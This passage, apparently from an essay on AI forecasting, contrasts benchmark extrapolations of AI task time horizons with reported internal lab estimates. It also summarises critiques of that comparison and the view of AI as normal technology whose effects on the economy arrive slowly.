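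Naam's case for slower progress no longer depends on complexity classes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how AI does at real research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolations give 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes and Google's about nine.

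Critics object that Naam may have chosen the wrong index for his extrapolations, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. The last objection could matter a lot at an 80% success rate, because no model could reach 80% on a sample of short tasks if a quarter of them were impossible. But a better index would probably not close a gap of more than a hundredfold, and other evidence also suggests a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the research group sets for an employee.

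In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly it has effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, which takes time. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

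Because this view does not depend on models being weak, new benchmark records don't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. The view would be in doubt if AI began to change the whole economy as quickly as it has changed mathematics, but so far it has not. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.
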